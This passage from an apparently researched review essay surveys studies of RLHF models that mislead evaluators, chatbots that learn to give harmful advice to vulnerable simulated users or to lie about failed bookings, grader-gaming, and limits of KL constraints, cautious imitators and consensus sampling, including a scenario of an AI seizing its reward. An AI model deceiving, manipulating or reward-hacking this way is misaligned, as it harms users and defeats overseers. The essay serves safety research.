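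This rules out the possibility that reinforcement learning makes an imitator's mistakes more convincing regardless of what it rewards. The models that misled people started from the same imitators as the control models, which suggests that starting from an imitator did not keep the control models honest.

The comparison is easier to interpret for programming than for question answering. The two programming runs differed in how many tests a program had to pass. In question answering, the true reward also ignored the argument, so training gave the model no reason to argue well. Evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counted as not approving. The control therefore can't separate the effect of rewarding correct answers from the effect of no longer rewarding persuasive arguments. A more informative control would reward a good argument only when the answer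 is right.

### The missing passages

The most serious criticism of the study comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who planned to build on its code and found problems in it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that neither question-answering reward model received the passage when scoring answers during training. Each received the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could not check the argument against the passage.

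The code cut the model's input to a few hundred tokens, so during training the model saw only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The evaluator hadn't read the full passages either, so on those questions the model could raise its score only by sounding right.

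They found the problem after noticing that each model they trained with the original code gave the same letter about 98% of the time, with some models favoring A and others B. The starting imitator already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

They then reran the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy after training reached 72%, compared with about 50% in the original, and the proxy reward rose along with it. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall, so they concluded that reward hacking had already disappeared.

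That last conclusion seems too strong, because Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking only if the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people approved of more answers while accuracy stayed about the same. A model whose proxy reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance could be learning to persuade people without becoming more accurate. Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators in their rerun, so they couldn't test whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

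The 72% result still matters because it limits how many wrong answers evaluators could accept. In the original version with the general reward, about half of the model's answers were wrong and evaluators accepted about 70% of those, so roughly 35% of all its answers were wrong but accepted. At 72% accuracy, that share could not exceed 28%, even if the evaluator accepted every wrong answer. When a model can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, answering correctly may be an easier way to raise the score than misleading the evaluator.

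The earlier post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* makes the same criticisms and includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who don't have time to check a long article, and that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short. They stand by describing the result as unintended because they neither prompted the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception.

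Their reply is reasonable about the reward model, since many real raters can't check what they read. It is less convincing about the shortened input, because the paper presents the method as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention that the model usually lacked the information it needed. However, rewarding correct answers in the control run did raise accuracy. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could still learn something from them, which weakens the criticism a little.

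The programming result holds up better under criticism. The experiment's code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, unreadable style. But the reward did depend on whether the program worked, at least on easy cases, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong this incentive is in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

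### How far the models moved from the imitators

It is unclear how tightly Wen and colleagues held the trained models to the imitators. They used PPO and say they followed common practice, which would normally include a KL penalty, but they don't report a penalty, its strength, or how far the trained models diverged. Chandna and colleagues list the KL penalty among the settings they had to adjust for the newer model, which suggests that the original code had one, but they don't give its value either. The study by Wen and colleagues therefore shows that starting from an imitator didn't prevent persuasive error, but not that a KL penalty of any particular strength failed to prevent it.

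By a rough calculation, even a KL budget of a quarter of a nat would have allowed the whole effect. Suppose each wrong answer either fools evaluators or doesn't. By the two-group formula from the section on guarantees, raising the share of wrong answers that fool people from 41.0% to 65.1% requires a divergence of only 0.12 nats, and the other two increases require 0.11 and 0.07 nats. The trained models probably diverged by much more than this, since training also changed their style and their choice of letter.

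Best-of-N selection would allow it too. Suppose a program draws two wrong answers from the starting imitator and returns the more convincing one. If wrong answers to every question are equally likely to fool people, the false positive rate rises from 41.0% to 65%, from 46.7% to 72%, and from 29.6% to 50%. Wen and colleagues measured almost the same rates after reinforcement learning. In practice, people are easier to fool on some questions than on others, so two draws would achieve somewhat less. Still, any constraint that permits a choice between two human-like answers would permit most of the increase.

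As with flattery, the behaviour was already common in the imitators, so it needed little amplification.

### Users who reward bad advice

Paid raters are strangers to the model, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. An assistant that learns from its own users' ratings may know a good deal about the person giving them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this case with simulated users. (Carroll also worked on the criticism of Wen and colleagues' study.)

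The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In each round, they took the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, updated the model, and collected new conversations.

There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit and were pleased if it encouraged them. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking system always returned an error that they couldn't see. In the third, users asked whether to do something risky for the first time. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

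Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model told a chef who was recovering from heroin addiction that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a couple that it had booked their anniversary dinner, although the booking system had failed. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The researchers found similar behaviour in three sizes of another model, Gemma 2.

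They then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The model still learned to give those users bad advice, while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of the others. It told them apart using notes about each user's character. In one pair of conversations, a restaurant owner described losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the model praised his courage and asked what lay behind the anger. When they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him to yell more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

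Explicit notes about gullibility make such targeting unrealistically easy, so Williams and colleagues tried subtler cues, and had half of the users reward bad advice. The model learned to target users even when the only clue was whether they liked red or blue. In the hardest versions, the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly or were identical, and the model could learn more from users' replies. Targeting was less accurate with these weaker clues: the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with users who hadn't rewarded the behaviour.

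These conditions are artificial. No real users took part, a real booking system doesn't fail every time, and risky choices don't reliably leave people happy. The experiments show what a model can learn when trained on ratings like these, but not how often real people give such ratings.

### Safeguards that failed

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

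Those tests were poor at detecting manipulation anyway. Models that had learned to manipulate users often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the targeted behaviour.

As another safeguard, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions, including one with a finer harm scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. In therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the overtly harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed.

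In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When the booking system failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring, suggested trying a shorter film first, and never mentioned the error. This tactic is harder for a judge to recognise as manipulation, because discouraging a purchase is often good advice.

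The researchers also gave some models a private space to reason before replying. Some of this reasoning looked like strategic manipulation, but the most noticeable effect was that the models came up with justifications for whatever training had rewarded. A developer who searched the reasoning only for explicit plans to deceive might therefore miss most of the problem.

### What held the chatbot near its starting point

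The training method, KTO, uses separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. It has a built-in restraint similar to DPO's. As a good answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, the pressure to raise its probability further weakens. A setting called β determines how quickly this pressure weakens.

Williams and colleagues set β to 0.1 in most runs, which only weakly restrains the model from drifting away from the reference model. By KTO's formula, once an answer has become 22,000 times likelier than under the reference model, training still pushes on it about four-fifths as hard as it did at the start. Their outline of the algorithm also doesn't specify whether the reference is the original chat model or the model from the previous round. If it is the latter, the small changes permitted in each round can add up without limit.

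Their early experiments used a simpler method, training the model to imitate its own best-rated conversations. The results were similar, though training was slower and less reliable. Imitating the best sixteenth of one's own answers resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/16. But its 16-fold cap applies to one round, and caps multiply over rounds of training as they do over messages in a conversation, so a limit that seems cautious in each round may provide almost no protection over a whole training run.

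Targeting also weakens any limit that averages over users. Suppose a chatbot initially encourages a relapse once in a million replies, and training makes it do so every time with the most vulnerable 2% of users. Its KL divergence from the original model is 13.8 nats per reply with those users but only 0.28 nats averaged over all users, which a developer might well consider safe. An ordinary KL penalty applies to each reply separately, so it isn't diluted in this way, but a limit on the average is. Best-of-N selection from the original model would cap the risk for each user separately.

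### Would a person have written these answers?

None of these studies tested whether people could tell the misleading answers from human writing, so we can judge only by reading the examples. The question-answering results seem human enough, since people who haven't done the reading also invent facts, quote selectively and stick to one side of an argument. The models may even have learned some of this from the demonstrations, because in a debate over two options somebody has to defend the wrong one. If anything, training made the answers more human-like, since a person arguing for option A rarely ends up supporting option B by accident.

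A human could plausibly have written the programs, too. Students often write tangled code that handles the easy cases and fails on the rest, and most of them aren't trying to fool anybody. A rule that rejected such code as not human-like would also reject a large share of honest human work.

The chatbot's behaviour is more mixed. A clerk who can't get the booking system to work might well ask whether the customer really wants to go. Claiming that a failed booking succeeded is worse, but some people would do it. A competent therapist would almost never recommend heroin to a recovering addict, though somebody on the internet probably has. Sampling from a faithful imitation of careful therapists, with a cap on how much more likely any reply could become, should have prevented nearly all such advice. A faithful imitation of internet users would provide much weaker protection.

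Filtering also made the booking assistant's behaviour more ordinary, so that it gave discouraging advice instead of lying outright. A human-likeness constraint could have the same effect, because it would remove the strange and flagrant ways to win approval and leave the familiar ones, which evaluators find hardest to object to.

The least human behaviour in these experiments is visible only across many answers. A person might answer B to one question, but nobody who had read the passages would answer B 98% of the time. Similarly, a bad friend might encourage one angry restaurant owner, but saying such things only to people who trust the speaker completely is more like what a con artist does. An overseer who checks replies one at a time for human-likeness would probably miss both patterns.

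## When the model of human behaviour is itself imperfect

The guarantees described earlier assume a base policy that gives every answer exactly as often as the trusted humans would. No real imitator does this, because imitators can't perform some human actions at all and no dataset shows what people would do in every situation. The resulting errors matter more when training also searches for high scores, since the search can settle on behaviour where the imitation is wrong.

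### Failing the way a human fails

Christiano's block-stacking robot can drop the blocks, as the human does 5% of the time, or stack them slowly, which the human never does. Dropping them every time gives a KL divergence from the human of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. Stacking them slowly even once in a thousand attempts makes the divergence infinite. Any finite KL limit therefore rules out slow stacking, the only useful thing the robot can do.

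Christiano concluded in Arbital's *Against mimicry* that training an AI to imitate its user doesn't guarantee that it will only do things the user would do, and that developers shouldn't want this guarantee. Because the AI can't imitate the user perfectly, its behaviour depends on how it approximates them.

A language model can have a similar problem when it lacks an expert's knowledge. A human expert looks up a figure and states it confidently. A model that can't look it up can still copy the confident tone, and an invented figure may resemble the expert's writing more closely than an admission of ignorance would. An overseer with no time to check will probably prefer the invented figure too.

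### A judge who can't spot a copy

Christiano also gave an example about plagiarism. Someone asks an AI for an original picture, and it copies an existing one with a few changes. The AI only needs to look at one picture, but to be sure that the result is original, an overseer would have to compare it with every existing picture. Even an overseer who is smarter than the AI may therefore give the copy a high rating.

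A judge of human-likeness, such as Eva in Christiano's imitation game, has the same difficulty. The human would have drawn an original picture, so an AI that copies one is not acting as the human would. But a judge who sees only the finished pictures may be unable to tell a copy from an original, and the AI then gets the same reward for copying as for drawing.

A rater can ask how the AI made the picture, and a record of what the AI looked at might reveal the source, unless the AI memorised the painting in training. The judge can't see that record, because it would show which picture the AI made. Christiano hoped that this kind of openness would also protect against approval hacking in general, since an overseer who knows that the AI chose an action to exploit his biases can discount it, but a judge who sees only the finished work lacks that protection.

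A check on human-likeness is therefore another evaluator that an AI can fool. The check still helps if it catches some of what the rater misses. A hurried rater might accept a forged quotation that a judge with a searchable library would catch, but neither would catch the copied picture. The base policy in RLHF is also such an evaluator, and the trained model can gain from any answer to which the base policy wrongly assigns a high probability.

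### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Cohen and colleagues examined what happens when an optimiser exploits errors of this kind. They first note that, measured by KL divergence, an AI can be very close to an imitator that is very close to the humans, and still be infinitely far from the humans. Ordinary distance doesn't allow this, since two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

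Suppose careful doctors never recommend a certain lethal dose, and a model trained on their answers recommends it once in 1,000 answers. The doctors' divergence from the model is ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks almost perfect. An AI that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the doctors. An AI allowed 6.9 nats (ln 1,000) of divergence from the model could recommend the lethal dose every time.

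Training an imitator to predict human text reduces the divergence of the humans from the imitator, but safety depends on the divergence of the trained AI from the humans, which training the imitator doesn't keep small. The training measure heavily penalises an imitator that treats something people do as impossible, but hardly penalises one that gives a little probability to things people never do.

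### Why new situations loosen the limit

More data should reduce errors on familiar questions. The paper's main theorem concerns unfamiliar situations, where even an ideal predictor should assign some probability to actions the humans would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out.

The ideal predictor is Bayesian. It starts with many hypotheses about how the humans choose their actions, gives more weight to those that predict the data well, and averages their predictions. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, a formal ideal in which the hypotheses are all possible computer programs and each additional bit of length halves a program's initial weight.

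Let U be the goal that training rewards, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, so simple things have a small K. For any target below the best achievable score, there is a policy π that beats the target and satisfies

KL(π‖π_base) < ln 2 × [K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d]

Here π_base is the ideal predictor, and the divergence covers everything the AI does from that point on. The number c is the target multiplied by the predictor's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant that covers the code for planning. (The paper states a slightly looser bound, but its proof gives this one.)

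The proof starts with any program that the predictor is considering as a model of the humans, and adds an instruction to behave as before until E happens and then pursue U. If the addition takes n bits (the total in the brackets), the new program starts with at least 1/2ⁿ of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so their relative weights stay the same however much data the predictor sees before then. When E happens, at least 1/2ⁿ of the predictor's total weight is on programs that now pursue U. The predictor therefore gives every course of action at least 1/2ⁿ of the probability that a policy pursuing U would give it, and the divergence of that policy from the predictor is at most n × ln 2 nats.

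The bound doesn't depend on how safe the humans are or how much data the predictor has. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before, but the benefit grows very slowly. To illustrate this, Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new event in your last month with the simplest new event in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The proof relies on the fact that reaching step T is a new event for every T, and some enormous numbers, such as a trillion trillion, have very short descriptions. An AI can imitate the predictor until such an event arrives, using none of its KL budget, and then use all of it.

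Cohen and colleagues worry about an AI capable enough to take control of its own reward. Maximizing total reward is a simple goal, and if seizing control is the only way to get nearly the maximum permanently, any policy that comes close enough to the maximum will seize control. This is the most severe form of approval hacking, and the one a human-likeness constraint seemed most likely to prevent.

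The theorem implies much less about a single short answer. A budget of 10 nats is only 14 bits, and no planning program is that short. If the added instruction took 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the guaranteed policy could be as far as 693 nats from the predictor. But the theorem concerns an AI's whole lifetime, and an agent that diverges by 0.01 nats per token reaches 693 nats in about 70,000 tokens.

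The argument also seems to conflict with Cohen's own defence of pure imitation. The theorem relies on models of people who plan like humans in most contexts and perfectly in a few, which Cohen and Hutter dismissed as needlessly complex. But such models still have some weight, even if it is low. An imitator that samples from its predictions would very rarely act on one, whereas an optimiser can seek out those rare actions because they score well.

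### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. A small sentiment model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The researchers also used Mixtral as the base policy and measured how far the teacher diverged from it.

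The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per nat on every token, but couldn't find a strength that worked. When the agent found a strategy that scored well enough, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

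The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored the empty reply as neutral, which earned the teacher 0.5. An empty exchange uses very few tokens, so the teacher could fit many of them into the space of one friendly exchange and earn 0.5 for each. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The agents with 10 nats didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but they used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

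GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The first percentage in each cell is the share of comparisons that the agent with the larger budget won, and the second is the share its opponent won.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base policy | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base policy | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
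| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

A policy that always does something can stay within 10 nats of the base policy only if the base policy does it at least once in about 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agents trained with a 10-nat limit had moved further from the human writers than from Mixtral.

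This is plausible, but they didn't check how common silence is in the training text. The internet also contains worksheets and damaged transcripts with nothing after a speaker's name, and Mixtral may have learned silence from those. In that case it would imitate teachers poorly because it was accurately imitating web pages. The KL limit would still have failed to keep the agent behaving like a teacher.

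### Total divergence and divergence per token

The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty replies, because Mixtral rarely starts a conversation with silence. But a language model continues patterns, so after several empty replies Mixtral predicted more of them, and staying silent used almost none of the budget. The policy in the theorem's proof also uses budget once, to switch to a simple behaviour, and needs little afterwards.

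The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The agents with a budget of 10 nats gave empty replies about as often as before, and those with 20 nats gave them more often, although a lower divergence per token might be expected to keep their behaviour closer to the base policy. A longer conversation has more tokens after the switch, and the switch uses no more of the budget.

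A per-token average can therefore make a large change look small. If the switch adds 15 nats of divergence, the average is 0.06 nats per token over 256 tokens, but only 0.0015 over 10,000. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total divergence for this reason.

A related weakness of a KL penalty is that it may prevent a switch in behaviour in short conversations but not in long ones. With β at 0.1, a switch that adds 15 nats of KL divergence incurs a one-time penalty of 1.5 points. If the switch then gains 0.1 points in every later reply, the gains equal the penalty after 15 replies.

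One reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper, commenting on the online forum LessWrong, compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with small alterations that cause a classifier to make large mistakes. The reader suggested checking text at several scales, because a conversation can look normal token by token but strange when summarised. Such a check might also catch a model that answers B 98% of the time. The reader noted that the check would need testing, and a summariser would be another evaluator with mistakes to exploit.

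### How much the silent teacher shows

The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. In the theorem, the dangerous policy is simple because "maximise U" is a short description of it, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for a different reason. They also used only one base model, one kind of reward and six agents. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a language model only loosely resembles it. Cohen and colleagues argue that a problem with ideal reasoning should still worry people building increasingly careful and open-minded predictors.

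The teacher's silence exploited a blind spot in the sentiment model, but anyone reading the conversation would notice the problem immediately. This is the main limitation of the example as evidence about manipulation. Deceiving a human reader takes a more elaborate strategy, which would quickly use up a KL budget if it required many unlikely words.

However, a swindle might require less departure from the language model's usual output than it appears. The model imitates many kinds of writer, and a few sentences in the style of a swindler could make the rest of a swindle likely, just as a few empty replies made more of them likely. If so, an optimiser would only have to depart from the usual output in the opening. The experiment doesn't test this.

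### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to replace the base policy with the more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator also uses many models of the human, but instead of averaging their predictions, it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. If the plausible models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human what to do.

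Suppose three equally plausible models predict what a doctor will recommend.

| Recommendation | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| See a specialist | 30% | 40% | 34.9% | 30% |
| Double the dose | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |

The cautious imitator recommends rest 60% of the time and a specialist 30% of the time, and asks the doctor in the remaining 10%. An ordinary average would recommend doubling the dose once in 3,000 answers, and an optimiser with a KL budget of 8 nats could then recommend it every time. The cautious imitator gives this recommendation a probability of zero, so an optimiser could not make it under any KL budget.

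To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model of the human is among those kept, the lowest probability for an action can't be higher than the human's real probability. It follows that

KL(π‖π_cautious) ≥ KL(π‖π_human)

for any policy π. An AI that stays within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the human. The true model remains plausible forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight, so a developer who wants 99% confidence has to set α at a hundredth of w.

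Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change of principle, from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The change restores the KL guarantee that a perfect imitator would give, with the same weaknesses. An action that the human would never take stays forbidden even in a new situation, but a manipulation that people use once in a million answers could still become common under a 10-nat budget. The remedy also doesn't prevent ordinary flattery. If every plausible model predicts that the human flatters 40% of the time, the lowest probability is also 40%, so the imitator has no reason to ask the human.

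### How often it has to ask

An imitator that always asked for help would be safe but useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over an infinite future, the expected total is finite. The imitator may keep asking forever, but its requests become rarer. The proof holds even if the environment doesn't restart after a mistake. Their example is an imitator that takes over writing emails for a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client.

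They also simulated an imitator at a travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant recommendation, an employee decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature one-third of the time, two-thirds of the time or always, and leaves if the choices clearly don't fit. The imitator considered about half a million models of the employee. At one point, the employee would have chosen a certain combination of features for the second client 22% of the time. The probability was between 11% and 44% under the plausible models, so the imitator chose that combination only 11% of the time.

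Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only three-eighths of the steps involved a client request, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of the steps where it had something to decide.

The theorem guarantees far less than this. If all the models began with equal weight, its upper bound on the sum of cubed probabilities in this example is about 10⁵⁰. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the bound's dependence on w a weakness, and suggest that watching the human for an initial period could reduce it in many cases.

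Another of their theorems limits how likely a bad event can become when the imitator acts in the human's place. The limit is zero for events the human would never cause. For other events, it falls slowly as the human becomes less likely to cause them. For sufficiently rare events, reducing the human's probability of causing them from one in N to one in N² lowers the limit only about eightfold.

### Why nobody can build it yet

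The cautious imitator has to track an enormous number of possible models of the human and compare their predictions for every action, whereas ordinary training produces a single network. Cohen and colleagues say that finding a practical approximation is an open problem, which is why they couldn't test the remedy on a language model. One option is to train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives to an action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses. Networks trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes in new situations, and comparing their predictions would then not reveal the problem.

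The guarantee also requires the true model of the human to be one of the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is unrealistic in many settings, since any computer model of a person will be at least slightly wrong. To set α, developers would have to estimate the true model's initial weight, and there is no general method for doing so. The imitator may discard the true model if α is too large, and will keep asking for help if α is too small.

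Readers on LessWrong also debated the goal itself. One argued that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something people can't do. Another argued that if you can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, you can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. A reply was that rewards extrapolate better than behaviour does. For example, you might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if you would never have taken some of the steps. The malaria example points to a drawback, because a cautious imitator would refuse or ask for help most often where an AI's methods are unlike a person's, including when those methods are better.

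Related work supports asking for help, though under other assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an AI must either keep asking a mentor forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an algorithm can learn in the standard sense, the AI can avoid both, and the rate at which it asks falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to environments with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states by letting the AI apply what it has learned to similar situations. These papers show that an AI can safely become self-sufficient under their assumptions, but they don't provide a cautious base policy for a language model.

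### Agreement among several models

Consensus sampling, a more recent method, is closer to something developers could use. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that a developer has k models and that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't know which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then averages the s lowest probabilities the models give that answer, divides this by the average of all k probabilities, and accepts the answer with the resulting probability. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it declines to answer. When s is one, it relies on the lowest probability, as the cautious imitator does.

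If the algorithm makes up to R attempts, its chance of returning a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. Suppose two of three models would write malicious code once in a million answers, and the third, which an attacker has compromised, writes it half the time. With ten attempts and s = 2, the algorithm returns malicious code at most once in 100,000 answers. It requires enough safe models but, unlike the cautious imitator, doesn't require a correct model of the human or an estimate of that model's initial weight.

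The algorithm also needs the safe models' output probabilities to overlap. If those of two safe models out of three overlap by at least 20%, the chance that the algorithm declines to answer after R attempts is at most 0.9^R, or about 12% for 20 attempts. But two harmless language models can assign very different probabilities to the same long text, so the algorithm might almost always decline. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. They expect more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas.

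The main practical test of consensus sampling used images. One of three sources secretly encoded a fictitious credit card number in its pictures, so picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts. It declined to answer 37% of the time when allowed one attempt and never when allowed four. The test was easy, because the two honest sources were the same model and the dishonest one gave no probability to any picture except its own. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which uses a record of failed attempts to identify and exclude unsafe models.

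Consensus sampling should work best against faults that only a minority of the models have, such as a hidden backdoor. Kalai and colleagues warn that it is less useful against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), because the same jailbreak often works on many models. Sycophancy poses a similar problem because models trained on similar text and ratings are likely to flatter in many of the same situations. Their agreement would make the algorithm more likely to accept the flattering answer.

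## Stricter constraints, better evaluators and shorter planning

Most of the trained models described so far either had a KL limit or started from an imitator and had no reported limit. A stronger kind of limit might therefore have prevented their failures. Some researchers have looked for one, while others have tried to repair the evaluator or to stop training from rewarding an action for what happens many steps later.

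### What the KL penalty does in practice

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as training raises a proxy reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored its answers with the gold model.

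As the language model moved away from the base policy, its gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the gold score R followed

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-N selection

R = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The researchers found the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. By these formulas, best-of-N selection loses its whole gain at four times the divergence at which the gold score peaks. Reinforcement learning loses it at about seven times.

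Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping it early would have. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

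*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length, which models can exploit to get higher ratings from a judge, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

A developer who relies on a KL limit therefore needs to know roughly where the peak is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. They proved that no way of using the comparisons can achieve more than

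average gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

If p is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so increasing the budget beyond 7.6 nats doesn't raise the ceiling on quality. Ten times as much data raises this threshold to only 9.9 nats, and the largest possible gain from 3.9σ to about 4.5σ. The researchers then ran experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. A law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in their results.

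These experiments leave out errors in the raters' own judgment, which matter most for approval hacking. The gold model both supplies the labels and defines what counts as good, so a small reward model can go wrong only by learning the gold model's preferences imperfectly. Real raters may prefer flattery, in which case more comparisons from them would teach the reward model that bias more accurately.

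### Training with and without the penalty

Developers differ on whether to use the penalty for tasks where a program can check the answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out in 2025, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable.

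Their experiments suggest that both choices can be sensible. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked each final answer and its format. In the other, a language model that could see the correct answer graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test problems each model solved.

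| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, AI grader | 1.5B, AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training produced outputs that fooled the AI grader, using tricks such as surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the larger model ended up far worse at mathematics than before. The penalty prevented that collapse. Where a program checked the answers, there was much less gaming to prevent, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 percentage points.

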